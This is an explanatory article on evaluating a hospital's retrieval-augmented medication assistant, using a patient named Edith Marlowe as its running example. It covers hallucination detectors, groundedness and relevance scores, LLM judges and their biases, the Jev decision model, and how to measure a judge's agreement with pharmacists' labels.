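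They tested five detectors on TRIVIA+ and three older collections: HaluEval, the question-answering part of RAGTruth, and a set of 100 questions called Dolly. Three of the detectors used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, one with a plain prompt, one with three added examples of past mistakes, and one with a prompt improved by Anthropic's software. The fourth was a Mistral model with seven billion parameters, fine-tuned on each collection's own examples. The fifth was SelfCheckGPT, run with two different models. The table gives precision and then recall.

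| Detector | HaluEval | RAGTruth | Dolly | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, plain prompt | 0.783 / 0.872 | 0.482 / 0.856 | 0.646 / 0.655 | 0.601 / 0.821 |
| Judge, with examples | 0.772 / 0.892 | 0.490 / 0.875 | 0.569 / 0.748 | 0.585 / 0.848 |
| Judge, improved prompt | 0.790 / 0.903 | 0.373 / 0.963 | 0.546 / 0.788 | 0.564 / 0.826 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral | 0.999 / 0.993 | 0.644 / 0.700 | Not tested | 0.581 / 0.772 |
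| SelfCheckGPT, Claude | 0.880 / 0.858 | 0.213 / 0.919 | 0.567 / 0.810 | 0.629 / 0.728 |
| SelfCheckGPT, GPT-4 mini | 0.891 / 0.848 | 0.209 / 0.938 | 0.547 / 0.845 | 0.486 / 0.835 |

Every detector had an F1 above 0.8 on HaluEval and below 0.7 on the other three collections. The fine-tuned model was almost perfect on HaluEval, but on TRIVIA+ more than 40% of its alarms were false and it missed 23% of the unfaithful answers.

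Part of the fall in precision reflects how common errors are rather than what kind they are. Half of HaluEval's answers are wrong, while the published scores imply that only about 18% of the RAGTruth answers in this test were. When errors are rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of all alarms even if the detector works equally well. False positive rates don't depend on how common errors are. The plain judge's rates, calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy, are about 24% on HaluEval, 20% on RAGTruth and 29% on TRIVIA+. Its recall also hardly changed between HaluEval and RAGTruth, so natural errors weren't clearly harder for it to detect.

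The fine-tuned model's false positive rate rose from 0.1% on HaluEval to about 9% on RAGTruth and 30% on TRIVIA+, as we would expect if it had learned accidental clues in HaluEval. A vendor's near-perfect score on deliberately written errors is therefore poor evidence of how a trained detector would handle the hospital's replies.

On HaluEval, the judge caught 87% of errors but flagged 24% of correct answers, while Sinha's judge caught 67% and flagged 7%. The models and prompts differed, but it looks as though judges also can't catch more errors without raising more false alarms. The two papers' results differ more for SelfCheckGPT. Sinha's version flagged every correct HaluEval answer, whereas the scores published by Chen and colleagues imply a rate of about one in ten, with a somewhat smaller share of errors caught. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold using the test answers, which improves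 the result, but probably not enough to explain the difference, so implementation details must matter a great deal.

All these judges are models from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better.

### Long documents and doubtful labels

Chen and colleagues also sorted the TRIVIA+ results by document length. Every detector had a lower F1 on documents longer than 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words.

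| Detector | Under 1,000 characters | 1,000 to 5,000 | Over 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, plain prompt | 0.712 | 0.722 | 0.621 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral | 0.725 | 0.702 | 0.504 |
| SelfCheckGPT, Claude | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.508 |

Unfaithful answers were also rarer for the longest documents (28%, compared with 37% for medium ones), which lowers F1 by itself. If the plain judge's recall and false positive rate had stayed at their overall levels, its F1 would still have fallen from about 0.71 to 0.64, so length may have hurt it only a little. The fine-tuned model's drop is too large to be explained by the rarity of unfaithful answers. Chen and colleagues had excluded the longest 16% of examples from its training because of their length, which probably contributed to the drop.

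A full medicine leaflet is usually longer than 800 words. The hospital can avoid some of the difficulty by giving the check only the passages relevant to each claim. But if its search picks the wrong passages, the check will flag claims that the rest of the leaflet supports.

People find this work hard too. After training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and when two of them agreed, they were right 89% of the time. Combining several people's labels improved accuracy, but some of the detectors' apparent mistakes are probably mistakes in the labels. When a judge flags an error that the annotators overlooked, the benchmark counts it as a false alarm. This problem is probably worse with the original RAGTruth labels, which left many errors unmarked.

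Using a language model instead of people to write the labels can make a judge look much better than it is. Chen and colleagues also had a language model label the answers, using the plain judge's prompt. The judge with examples had an F1 of 0.93 against those labels, compared with 0.69 against the human labels. The labels probably came from the same model as the judge, since they were exactly as accurate as the plain judge, so the labels and the judge would have shared many errors. A hospital that used one model both to label its test replies and to check them could get similarly inflated results without knowing it.

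### Supported but false, true but unsupported

Even a perfect groundedness check would establish only that the reply agrees with its sources. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) justifies this narrower aim by noting that a RAG system is supposed to answer from its passages. Checking against sources also suits questions whose answers change, such as what a subscription includes, because the company's current documents are a better guide than what the model learned in training.

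Annotators for TRIVIA+ had to mark an answer "supported" if the article supported it, even when the answer was clearly wrong. They marked one answer "not mentioned" because it included a film executive's job title that the article didn't give.

Applied to medication advice, the rule can give a safe reply a lower score than a dangerous one:

| Reply to Marlowe | Claims the passages support | Score | Problem |
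|---|---|---|---|
| Missed-dose advice, then "ibuprofen is fine" | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | Could cause bleeding |
| The same advice, then "avoid ibuprofen, take paracetamol" | 3 of 5 | 0.60 | None |
| Missed-dose advice from another medicine's leaflet | All | 1.00 | May be wrong for apixaban |
| Missed-dose advice from a withdrawn leaflet | All | 1.00 | May be out of date |
| Correct missed-dose advice that omits a warning in her discharge note | All | 1.00 | She never learns of the warning |

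The correct advice about painkillers scores 0.60 because it contains two claims that the leaflet passage doesn't support, while the dangerous advice contains only one. With a threshold of 0.7, the hospital would block the safe reply and show the dangerous one. Retrieving the NHS page on other medicines would fix both scores, so improving the search may be the best way to improve this check.

If the search returns the leaflet for a different blood thinner, the reply can match it word for word and still be wrong for Marlowe. The hospital can prevent this with an ordinary rule that the leaflet's medicine must match the one in her record. Someone also has to remove old leaflets when new ones appear. The groundedness check can't catch a wrong or outdated leaflet, because it treats the retrieved text as correct.

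The formula counts only the claims in a reply, so leaving out a warning can't lower the score. Suppose Marlowe's discharge note tells her to stop taking apixaban two days before an operation, and the operation is tomorrow. A reply that explains what to do about a missed tablet could agree entirely with the leaflet and still lead her to take a tablet she should leave out. To catch the omission, the hospital would have to list the warnings in her note and check that the reply includes each one that applies.

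### What a check would have caught at Air Canada

Whether a reply counts as supported can depend on which source it is checked against, as a dispute over an airline's chatbot shows. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about bereavement fares in November 2022, on the day their grandmother died. According to the chatbot, customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt booked flights at full price and applied in time. Air Canada refused because its policy, stated on a page linked in the chatbot's answer, didn't allow applications after travel.

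The part of the chatbot's answer that the tribunal quotes makes roughly four claims: reduced fares exist, customers who need to travel at once can apply after buying a ticket, customers who have already travelled can also apply, and the deadline is 90 days. The policy page contradicts the third claim. An entailment classifier or a model judge that compared this claim with the page would probably have caught the error. An embedding check might well have missed it, since the claim and the page concern the same fares. A check that averaged over claims might also have missed it, because the answer would score 0.75, the same as Marlowe's, if the page supported the other three claims.

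All this assumes that the check used the policy page. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. The conversation took place a few weeks before the release of ChatGPT, so the chatbot may well have used answers that an employee had written in advance. If so, or if it drew on an old version of the policy, its answer could have matched its source, and a groundedness check against that source would then have found nothing wrong.

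A check against the current policy page would have worked in either case. The airline could even have run it on a list of common questions before any customer saw an answer. But somebody there would first have had to decide which page was authoritative, and then keep it up to date. The hospital has to make the same decision about its leaflets, discharge notes and any answers its staff have written.

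Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct information elsewhere on its website. The tribunal rejected this because it saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. It found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages. The decision suggests that linking to the right leaflet may not excuse a wrong answer, though a small-claims ruling about air fares doesn't settle what a hospital owes its patients.

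## Scoring whether a reply answers the question

A reply can agree with every source without answering the question. If Edith Marlowe asked about her missed tablet and the assistant explained what apixaban is for, each claim might come from the leaflet, but she wouldn't know what to take tonight. Developers therefore add two relevance scores. Context relevance measures whether the retrieved passages bear on the question. Answer relevance measures whether the reply addresses the question, regardless of whether the reply is true.

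*LLM-FACETS* (2026) describes an auditing tool that shows both scores next to the groundedness score, so that non-programmers can trace an invented claim back to a bad search.

### Scoring the passages

To measure context relevance, Es and colleagues had a language model copy out the sentences in the passages that could help answer the question, then divided their number by the total number of sentences. They wanted to penalise irrelevant text because long passages cost more to process and models often make poor use of information in the middle of them.

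For Marlowe, this formula can give the worse search a higher score. Suppose the search finds three sentences about missed doses, and all three help. The score is 3/3, or 1.00, although none of them covers painkillers. If the search also finds a 20-sentence page on other medicines, with two sentences on avoiding ibuprofen and taking paracetamol instead, the score falls to 5/23, or about 0.22, although the model now has the warning she needs.

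A hospital assistant needs complete information more than it needs short passages. He, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) reached the same view in *ASTRID*, which evaluates an automated telephone assistant that answers patients' questions after cataract surgery. They replaced the fraction with a yes-or-no label for whether the passages are relevant to the question. But the missed-dose sentences could still pass under a single label, because they are relevant to half of Marlowe's message. The hospital would do better to split her message into its two questions and label the passages for each.

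Another option is to score how high the useful passages rank in the search results. *ragR* (Rehman, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure called context precision. For each useful passage, the software calculates what share of the passages up to and including that one are useful, then averages those shares. If only the first and third passages are useful, the score is (1/1 + 2/3) / 2, or about 0.83. If only the fourth and fifth are, it is (1/4 + 2/5) / 2, or about 0.33. The score doesn't drop for irrelevant passages below the last useful one, or for useful passages that the search missed.

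### Working backwards from the reply

In 2023, Es and colleagues introduced a method for scoring answer relevance that many tools still use, and the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists it. The method is based on the idea that if a reply answers a question well, a reader should be able to guess the question from the reply alone.

1. A language model reads the reply, without the original question, and writes several questions that it could be answering. Ragas, the software that grew out of the paper, generates three by default.
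2. An embedding model turns the original question and each generated question into a list of numbers.
3. The software calculates the cosine similarity between the original question and each generated one, and averages the results.

If q is the embedding of the original question and g₁ to gₙ are the embeddings of the generated ones, then:

answer relevance = [cos(q, g₁) + cos(q, g₂) + … + cos(q, gₙ)] / n

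cos(q, g) = (q · g) / (|q| × |g|)

The top of the second fraction is the sum of the products of numbers in the same position in the two lists. The bottom is the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its numbers' squares.

Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose Marlowe asks "What should I do about a missed apixaban tablet?" and the embedding is (3, 4). The assistant tells her to take it now and the next one at the usual time. The language model generates three questions, with these invented embeddings:

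| Generated question | Embedding | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| What should I do if I miss a tablet? | (5, 12) | 0.97 |
| When do I take my next tablet? | (4, 3) | 0.96 |
| Can I take a missed tablet late? | (12, 5) | 0.86 |

For the second question, the calculation is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 24/25 = 0.96. The average of the three is 0.93.

The method can detect a reply that answers only part of a question. *Response Relevancy*, a page of the Ragas documentation, gives an example in which someone asks where France is and what its capital is. The reply "France is in western Europe" produces only questions about location, which are less similar to the original than questions covering both parts. If the hospital's groundedness check silently removed the sentence about Marlowe's shoulder, the answer relevance score should fall.

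Even an ideal reply rarely scores 1. In the documentation's example, a direct answer about the date of the first Super Bowl scores 0.917. A good reply to Marlowe's real message would probably score lower still, because she mentions church bells and a tower, and no good reply would lead a model to generate a question about those.

### Asking a judge instead

A developer can also give a model judge the question and the reply and ask for a grade. Es and colleagues compared this approach with their reverse-question score on the same 50 questions as in their groundedness test. ChatGPT wrote one ordinary answer and one deliberately incomplete answer to each question, and people chose the more relevant of the two. The reverse-question score matched people's choices 78% of the time. ChatGPT's grades from 0 to 10 matched them 52% of the time, and its direct picks of the better answer matched 40% of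 the time.

Those results for direct grading are no better than chance, but they come from a 2023 model, and newer judges would probably do much better. The test also covered only incomplete answers, so it doesn't show how either method handles a false answer or a refusal.

A judge has one clear advantage for a hospital because the developer can write the criteria. For example, the developer could tell the judge to give full marks to a reply that declines to answer because the passages don't contain the information. The reverse-question method has no obvious place for such a rule. But judges also make mistakes.

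### Four replies about painkillers

Suppose Marlowe asks about painkillers, and the search finds only the passage about missed doses. The table gives the answer relevance scores we would expect from how the method works, not measured results.

| Question | Reply | Likely answer relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Which painkiller can I take with apixaban? | "You can take paracetamol with apixaban." | High |
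| Which painkiller can I take with apixaban? | "You can take ibuprofen with apixaban." | Equally high |
| Which painkiller can I take with apixaban? | "My leaflet doesn't cover painkillers. Please ask your pharmacist." | 0 |
| How many ibuprofen tablets can I take with apixaban? | "Don't take ibuprofen unless your doctor has agreed to it. You can take paracetamol." | Lower than for a reply that gives a number |

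The first two replies differ by one word. A model would probably generate "Which painkiller can I take with apixaban?" from either, so the correct reply and the dangerous one would get the same score. This is expected, since the Ragas documentation says the score doesn't evaluate factual accuracy.

The refusal scores 0 because it is noncommittal. While generating questions, the model also flags noncommittal replies, such as "I don't know". In AutoRAG-Research's *Response Relevancy*, a reimplementation of the Ragas method, the software sets the score to 0 if the model flags the reply every time it generates a question. The refusal therefore scores far below the advice to take ibuprofen, even though it is the safest reply the assistant can give without a source.

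In the last row, Marlowe's question assumes that ibuprofen is safe for her. From the reply that corrects this assumption, a model might generate "Can I take ibuprofen with apixaban?", which is close to her question but different. If the assistant had instead answered "Up to two tablets, three times a day", the model would probably generate a question about how many tablets to take, which is what she asked. The method would then score this answer higher than the correction, even though following it could make her bleed.

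Context relevance is 0 in all four cases, since nothing in the missed-dose passage helps with painkillers. The score can't separate good replies from bad ones because the calculation doesn't use the reply. But it does show that the search failed, so the assistant was right to refuse.

He and colleagues dropped answer relevance for similar reasons. They argue that it depends too much on matching topics and can't identify a proper refusal. The similarity calculation is also the same for every patient, while the right response, they point out, depends on who is asking. In their view, an assistant for eye surgery patients shouldn't answer a question about stomach cramps and vomiting, but an answer is critical for someone just home from bowel surgery.

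Their replacement, refusal accuracy, is a yes-or-no label for whether the assistant declined when it had no relevant information. To test it, they added 45 out-of-scope questions, chosen by clinicians, to a set built from real cataract patients' questions. They report that language models applying their measures can agree closely with human raters.

### How well the scores agree with people

Rehman and colleagues compared Ragas-style scores with two people's ratings of answers to 30 questions on each of three texts: an anatomy textbook, a policy brief on social media, and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. The raters marked each answer as fully, partly or not relevant, and the researchers converted the software's scores to the same scale. The converted scores matched the human ratings for 90% of the anatomy answers, 80% of the policy answers and 82% of the Alice answers.

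These figures are weak evidence, because the raters marked every anatomy and policy answer as fully relevant. A program that always printed "fully relevant" would have agreed with them 100% of the time. The Alice answers are a slightly better test, because the raters marked a few of them down. Cohen's kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A version that gives partial credit for near misses came to −0.07 on these answers, because the software marked down different answers from the ones the raters did. With so few bad answers, the study can't show whether the score detects them. The researchers also left out questions that the texts couldn't answer, because the software isn't designed to score refusals.

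The results for passages are more convincing. The raters labelled 450 retrieved passages as useful or not useful, and both labels were common. The software agreed with the raters on 81% to 88% of the passages, with a kappa between 0.59 and 0.72.

A strong correlation with human ratings can be misleading, as Brabant (2026) explains in *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts*. At the French telecoms company Orange, two people rated one system's replies to 96 business questions, and Brabant compared their ratings with scores from four software libraries. Claim recall, a score for the retrieved passages, had a correlation of almost 0.7 with the ratings of the replies. A more direct measure of the search, the share of the necessary words that it found, had a correlation of only 0.35. Brabant suspects that claim recall partly reflects how hard each question is.

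A score that ignored the reply and measured only how easy the question is would still correlate with human ratings, because easy questions tend to get better replies. But it would give every system the same score, so it would be useless for choosing between them. Brabant recommends testing scores on at least two systems. The hospital could then check, for each question, whether the version of the reply that scores higher is the one its pharmacists prefer.

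Automatic relevance labels can work well for ranking whole systems. At TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, human assessors and a group of language models labelled documents for the same 22 complex requests. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, ranked 46 sets of search results twice, once with each group's labels. The same two sets came first and second both times, and the full rankings were very similar. The results varied more on individual requests.

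In a separate task, research groups submitted their own automatic labels for individual documents. The best submissions agreed with the human assessors only 30% to 34% of the time. The organisers counted ties separately, so some of the rest were ties rather than disagreements. Labels with so little agreement are still a poor basis for deciding whether an individual reply is good enough to show a patient.

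### A test on call summaries

A score that works well on one collection can fail on another, so published results may not show a hospital which scores to use. *Scalable Oversight* (Retolaza Ardanaz, July 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, tested automatic scores on summaries of customer calls at KPN, a Dutch telecoms company. Human reviewers passed 12 of the 45 summaries, failed 20 and left 13 undecided. The thesis then measured how well each score separated the passes from the failures.

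Retolaza Ardanaz repeated the test on 100 public cases, built from a sample of 34. In these cases, the reference for what counted as acceptable came from automatic measures of factual consistency instead of human review. The table gives Cohen's kappa for five of the scores.

| Score | KPN summaries | Public cases |
|---|---|---|
| Answer relevance | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Context relevance | 0.00 | 0.03 |
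| Faithfulness | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Answer correctness | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Semantic similarity | 0.23 | 1.00 |

The thesis concludes that "proxy relevance is strongly benchmark-dependent". Here "proxy relevance" means how useful any score is as a stand-in for acceptability, not answer relevance in particular. Answer correctness and semantic similarity changed most, as both were perfect on the public cases and weak on KPN's. Answer relevance was weak on both sets.

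The numbers are rough. Each score used the threshold that worked best on the cases being tested, which inflates the results, and 32 summaries is a small sample. Some scores were also missing for part of the cases. Retolaza Ardanaz warns that the two tests used different versions of the factuality measures, so the comparison isn't controlled. A call summary also doesn't answer a question, so answer relevance might do better on a hospital assistant's replies.

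### Where relevance scores help

Context relevance is most useful for finding faults in the search. If someone accidentally deletes the apixaban leaflet from the hospital's collection, the model might keep answering fluently from its training. Answer relevance could then stay high, but context relevance for questions about apixaban should drop the same day.

Both scores can also help the hospital compare two versions of the assistant on the same questions, provided it handles refusals separately. Suppose the leaflets cover 90 of 100 test questions. Version A answers those 90 and refuses the other ten, while version B answers all 100, making up answers to the ten that the leaflets don't cover. If every answer scores 0.90 for relevance and every refusal scores 0, version A averages 0.81 and version B averages 0.90, so a hospital choosing by average relevance would pick the version that makes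 up answers. It should instead compare answer relevance only on the 90 covered questions, and use the other ten to test whether each version refuses.

Finally, the hospital can track weekly averages to notice changes. A fall in answer relevance might mean that patients have started asking about a new medicine, that the provider has updated its model, or that the assistant is refusing more often. The average doesn't show which of these happened, so someone has to read a sample of the low-scoring replies. If the hospital switches to a new embedding model, it should rescore some old replies first, to keep the averages comparable.

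## Using a language model to grade replies

Groundedness and relevance scores leave out much of what a pharmacist would check in a reply, such as whether it includes the necessary warnings and tells a worried patient when to ring for help. The hospital can describe these requirements in ordinary language and have a language model grade each reply against them.

### Building a judge

The developer first writes specific criteria, such as "The reply doesn't recommend any medicine that the documents tell this patient to avoid." "Is this reply safe?" is a worse criterion because the judge has to work out what "safe" means. The prompt also has to include Edith Marlowe's question, the reply and the relevant documents. Without the NHS page on other medicines, the judge could rely only on what it learned about ibuprofen in training.

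Next, the developer lists the permitted answers, here "met", "not met" and "can't tell". The judge can choose "can't tell" instead of guessing when the documents don't cover a medicine. A few graded examples can show which replies meet the criterion, such as "check with your doctor before taking ibuprofen". Examples don't always help, and they hardly changed the judge's results on TRIVIA+.

Developers often ask the grading model for a short reason before its verdict, so that it compares the reply with the documents before deciding. A pharmacist can use the reason to find the disputed sentence quickly, but the verdict can be wrong even when the reason is convincing.

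The application also has to read the verdict automatically. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) first let Gemini 2.5 Pro state its verdict in free text, and the software failed to extract one from about 24% of the answers. Ayyagari then switched to structured output, a feature that makes the model fill in a field with one of the permitted answers.

If the hospital has several criteria, the judge can grade a reply on all of them at once or on one at a time. Separate grading should stop a good impression on one criterion from raising the marks on the others. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran three judges both ways in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. Separate grading cost roughly 1.2 to 1.8 times as much and made little difference to their main conclusions.

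### Verdicts, scores and comparisons

A yes/no verdict is the easiest to act on because the application can block any reply that fails a criterion. A numerical score needs a threshold, and the right threshold depends on the judge. When Ayyagari had several judges score the same answers from 1 to 10, their average scores differed by about two points. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests on learners' essays, 36% of the marks people gave were at levels 4 and 5, compared with no more than about 4% for any LLM judge. If a hospital blocked every reply scored below 4, it would block far more replies using those judges' scores than using its pharmacists' scores.

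A judge can also compare two replies and pick the better one. This helps a developer choose between two versions of the assistant, but it can't show that either reply is safe, since both might recommend ibuprofen.

A model comparing two answers can also pick a winner when there is hardly any difference between them. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare pairs of good answers to 29 questions, 50 times each. The same models scored every answer separately 50 times. The average scores within a pair differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, on a scale of 1 to 10. Yet the judges often picked winners, and on average 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair went against the majority verdict for that pair. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so order may explain part of the disagreement.

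### Order, wording and length

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges. To measure the effect of order, they showed judges each pair of answers in both orders. If order had no effect, the first answer would win half the time. The deviation from half ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open-weight model. Order mattered more on harder questions. Swapping the answers changed the median judge's verdict on 9% of pairs in MT-Bench, a set of general chat questions, and on 17% in JudgeBench, which tests whether judges can recognise correct answers to difficult problems.

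Older open-weight models did much worse. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that judges from four such families reversed their choice on 55% of pairs when the order of the two replies was swapped. A judge choosing at random would reverse only about half, so these judges must often have chosen by position instead of content.

The hospital can avoid this problem by grading one reply at a time, but it still has to choose how to word the prompt. When Yagubyan reworded the judge's instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in a quarter of the cases tested.

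The evidence is mixed on whether judges favor longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between an answer's extra length and the verdict for any of their 21 judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that most of its judges preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones. The two papers measured the effect differently, and either result might not hold for the hospital's prompt. The hospital could test its own judge by adding a harmless sentence to some replies and counting how many verdicts change.

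### Favouring the same model family

A judge may also favour replies from its own model family, but this is hard to measure because those replies may simply be better. Awuni and colleagues had one judge from each of four families compare answers by all four to 194 prompts, which produced 9,312 verdicts. Qwen's answers were the strongest in the test and Yi's the weakest. Such differences in quality can distort the obvious measure of bias, which is how much more support a judge gives its own family than it gives the others. By that measure, the Qwen judge looked strongly biased, by 16 percentage points, and the Yi judge looked neutral.

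The researchers therefore held the answers fixed and changed the judge. Gemma's answers received 54.3% of the available support from the Gemma judge and 45.9% from the other three, a difference of 8.4 points. The difference was 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi, and 3.4 for Llama. Adjusting for which answers people preferred didn't reduce the effect. Familiarity may explain much of it. Text from a judge's own model family was more predictable to that judge, and accounting for this cut the estimated effect by 61%.

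*CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, reports a modest effect of the same kind among Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, too small to change the models' ranking. Using a judge from a different model family than the assistant is an easy precaution, but models from different families can still make the same mistakes.

### Different verdicts on the same reply

Developers often set a judge's temperature to zero, which makes the model choose the most likely token at each step and should make its verdicts repeatable. Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each at that setting on one cloud platform. On a set of 500 prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts between runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5% and 10%. Most items got the same verdict every time, but on the items where Gemini was inconsistent at all, about 40% of its verdicts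 flipped.

The hospital could run the judge three times and send any split verdict to a pharmacist, but all three runs can agree on a wrong verdict. Qwen 3 8B was among the most repeatable judges in Norman and colleagues' study and also the most influenced by order. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, similarly found judges that scored consistently but too harshly or too leniently, each in its own way. Averaging more runs of such a judge makes the score more precise without removing this bias.

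### Questions the judge can't answer itself

A judge often has to solve a problem before it can tell whether someone else's answer is right. On JudgeBench, judges' agreement with the correct labels (Cohen's kappa) ranged from 0.27 for Mixtral 8x22B to 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. On MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, the same 21 judges all scored between 0.38 and 0.51. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, so a hospital that chose its judge by MT-Bench could easily pick one that fails on hard questions.

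Giving the judge the right answer doesn't always solve this. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced the reference answers with different ones and told judges to mark by them. The judges tended to follow their own knowledge when it conflicted with the new reference, and the problem almost disappeared when the two matched. If the NHS changed its advice on missed doses, a judge that had learned the old advice might fail replies that correctly follow the new leaflet. The hospital could check for this by altering the advice in some test leaflets and seeing whether the verdicts change with it.

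### Why use a judge at all

For many of the hospital's requirements, a judge is the only practical automatic check. Nobody can write a search pattern for "the reply tells the patient when to seek urgent help", and a trained classifier would first need many labelled replies, while a judge needs only a sentence stating the requirement. Rao and Callison-Burch gave three low-priced models criteria from HealthBench, a set of health chatbot replies that people had graded, with no examples or tuning. The models matched the human majority verdict 70%, 76% and 80% of the time, before correction for chance.

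Judges can also hold their own against trained detectors, as the plain-prompt judge did against the fine-tuned model on TRIVIA+.

Language model judges also improve as the underlying models do. On JudgeBench, the kappa for OpenAI's models rose from 0.31 with GPT-4o to 0.49 with GPT-4.1 and 0.61 with GPT-5.4. The hospital would get that improvement by changing the model its application calls, whereas a classifier has to be retrained to improve. Most of the judges in these studies are several months behind the best models, so the hospital could probably do better than the published figures.

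### Jev and the promise of calibrated probabilities

The hospital needs a dependable probability to weigh missed problems against false alarms, and a written verdict doesn't come with one. In September 2026, the company TypeSafe released Jev, a model that takes a text, a question and a list of possible answers, and returns a probability for each answer without writing anything. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) reviews the first 28 papers on models of this type. It reports typical response times of 0.15 to 0.45 seconds and notes that TypeSafe hasn't published Jev's architecture or training data.

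Rao and Callison-Burch paid six cents for about 5,000 verdicts from Jev, and the three LLM judges cost 29 to 325 times as much. Jev's accuracy differed significantly from the judges' in only eight of 27 comparisons. Jev was more accurate in four of those and less accurate in the other four.

*Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev on 44 benchmarks of failures such as unsupported claims and privacy violations. With one general question per benchmark and no training examples, Jev scored a randomly chosen failure higher than a randomly chosen harmless item 89% of the time on the median benchmark.

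The probabilities themselves were less reliable. With all the benchmarks pooled, Jev's probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by an average of 0.047. Within a single benchmark, the median gap was 0.168, more than twice what chance alone would produce in a perfectly calibrated model. Jev overestimated how common failures were on some benchmarks and underestimated it on others, and these errors partly cancelled out when pooled. A hospital has only its own patients' replies, so the larger figure is the relevant one.

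The earlier threshold of about 0.02, for misses 50 times as harmful as false alarms, works only if a score of 0.02 means a one-in-50 chance. Tang and Zheng also report that Jev's probabilities come in steps of 0.01 and never fall below 0.01, so the threshold would be one step above the lowest possible score. The hospital would have to set the threshold from its own labelled replies instead. Guo and colleagues found that ten labelled items raised the median F1 from 0.71 to 0.79, but it fell slightly on the benchmarks with the most trustworthy labels.

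High confidence doesn't guarantee a correct verdict either. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that when Jev was asked to choose the better of two answers and was at least 90% confident in its choice, it was wrong about 2% of the time on easy pairs and 10% on hard ones.

The medical results are mixed. *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 models, including two versions of Jev, on 15 medical datasets. Jev answered 75% to 77% of questions about clinical text correctly, close to the best models, but only 36% to 39% of those about numerical measurements, compared with 58% for the best model. The tasks most like the hospital's were finding errors in medical text, assessing risky documents and choosing suitable medicines. Jev got about 59% of these right, and no model got more than 63%. All the models had to answer without reasoning first,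 so a judge that reasons might do better. Most models were poor at recognising when none of the options was correct, which is a serious weakness in a check that should sometimes answer "can't tell".

### Testing a judge against pharmacists

The hospital should test any judge on replies from its own assistant. Two pharmacists would label each reply independently, without seeing the judge's verdict, and then settle their disagreements. Their initial level of agreement is a realistic target for the judge. In one of Guo and colleagues' tests, human annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.74 and with Jev at 0.75.

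Suppose the check in the earlier table of 1,000 replies was a model judge. It flagged 80 replies that the pharmacists also flagged and passed 855 that they also passed, so they agreed on 93.5%. A judge that passed every reply would still have agreed with the pharmacists on 90%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement we would expect by chance, then:

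κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The pharmacists flagged 10% of the replies and the judge flagged 12.5%. If both had flagged replies at random at those rates, they would both have flagged 0.10 × 0.125 = 1.25% and both have passed 0.90 × 0.875 = 78.75%. So pₑ is 0.80, and:

κ = (0.935 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) ≈ 0.68

For the judge that passed everything, pₒ and pₑ are both 0.90, so kappa is 0.

Kappa also depends on how common the problem is. If only 1% of the replies contained an unsupported claim, a judge with the same recall and false positive rate would have a kappa of about 0.22. The hospital should therefore report recall and the false positive rate alongside kappa.

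Norman and colleagues warn that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48. Correcting for chance explains only part of that drop. With three possible verdicts and chance agreement of one-third, as they assume, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. Most of the remaining drop is probably because their agreement figure excludes pairs that people called a tie, while the kappa apparently includes them. Their advice to report kappa is still sound, but the agreement and kappa figures have to cover the same items.

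Small samples can also make a judge look better than it is. In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026), a human reviewer checked 50 of a judge's verdicts on regulatory answers and agreed with all of them. But a judge that was wrong 6% of the time would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of making no mistakes in a sample that size.

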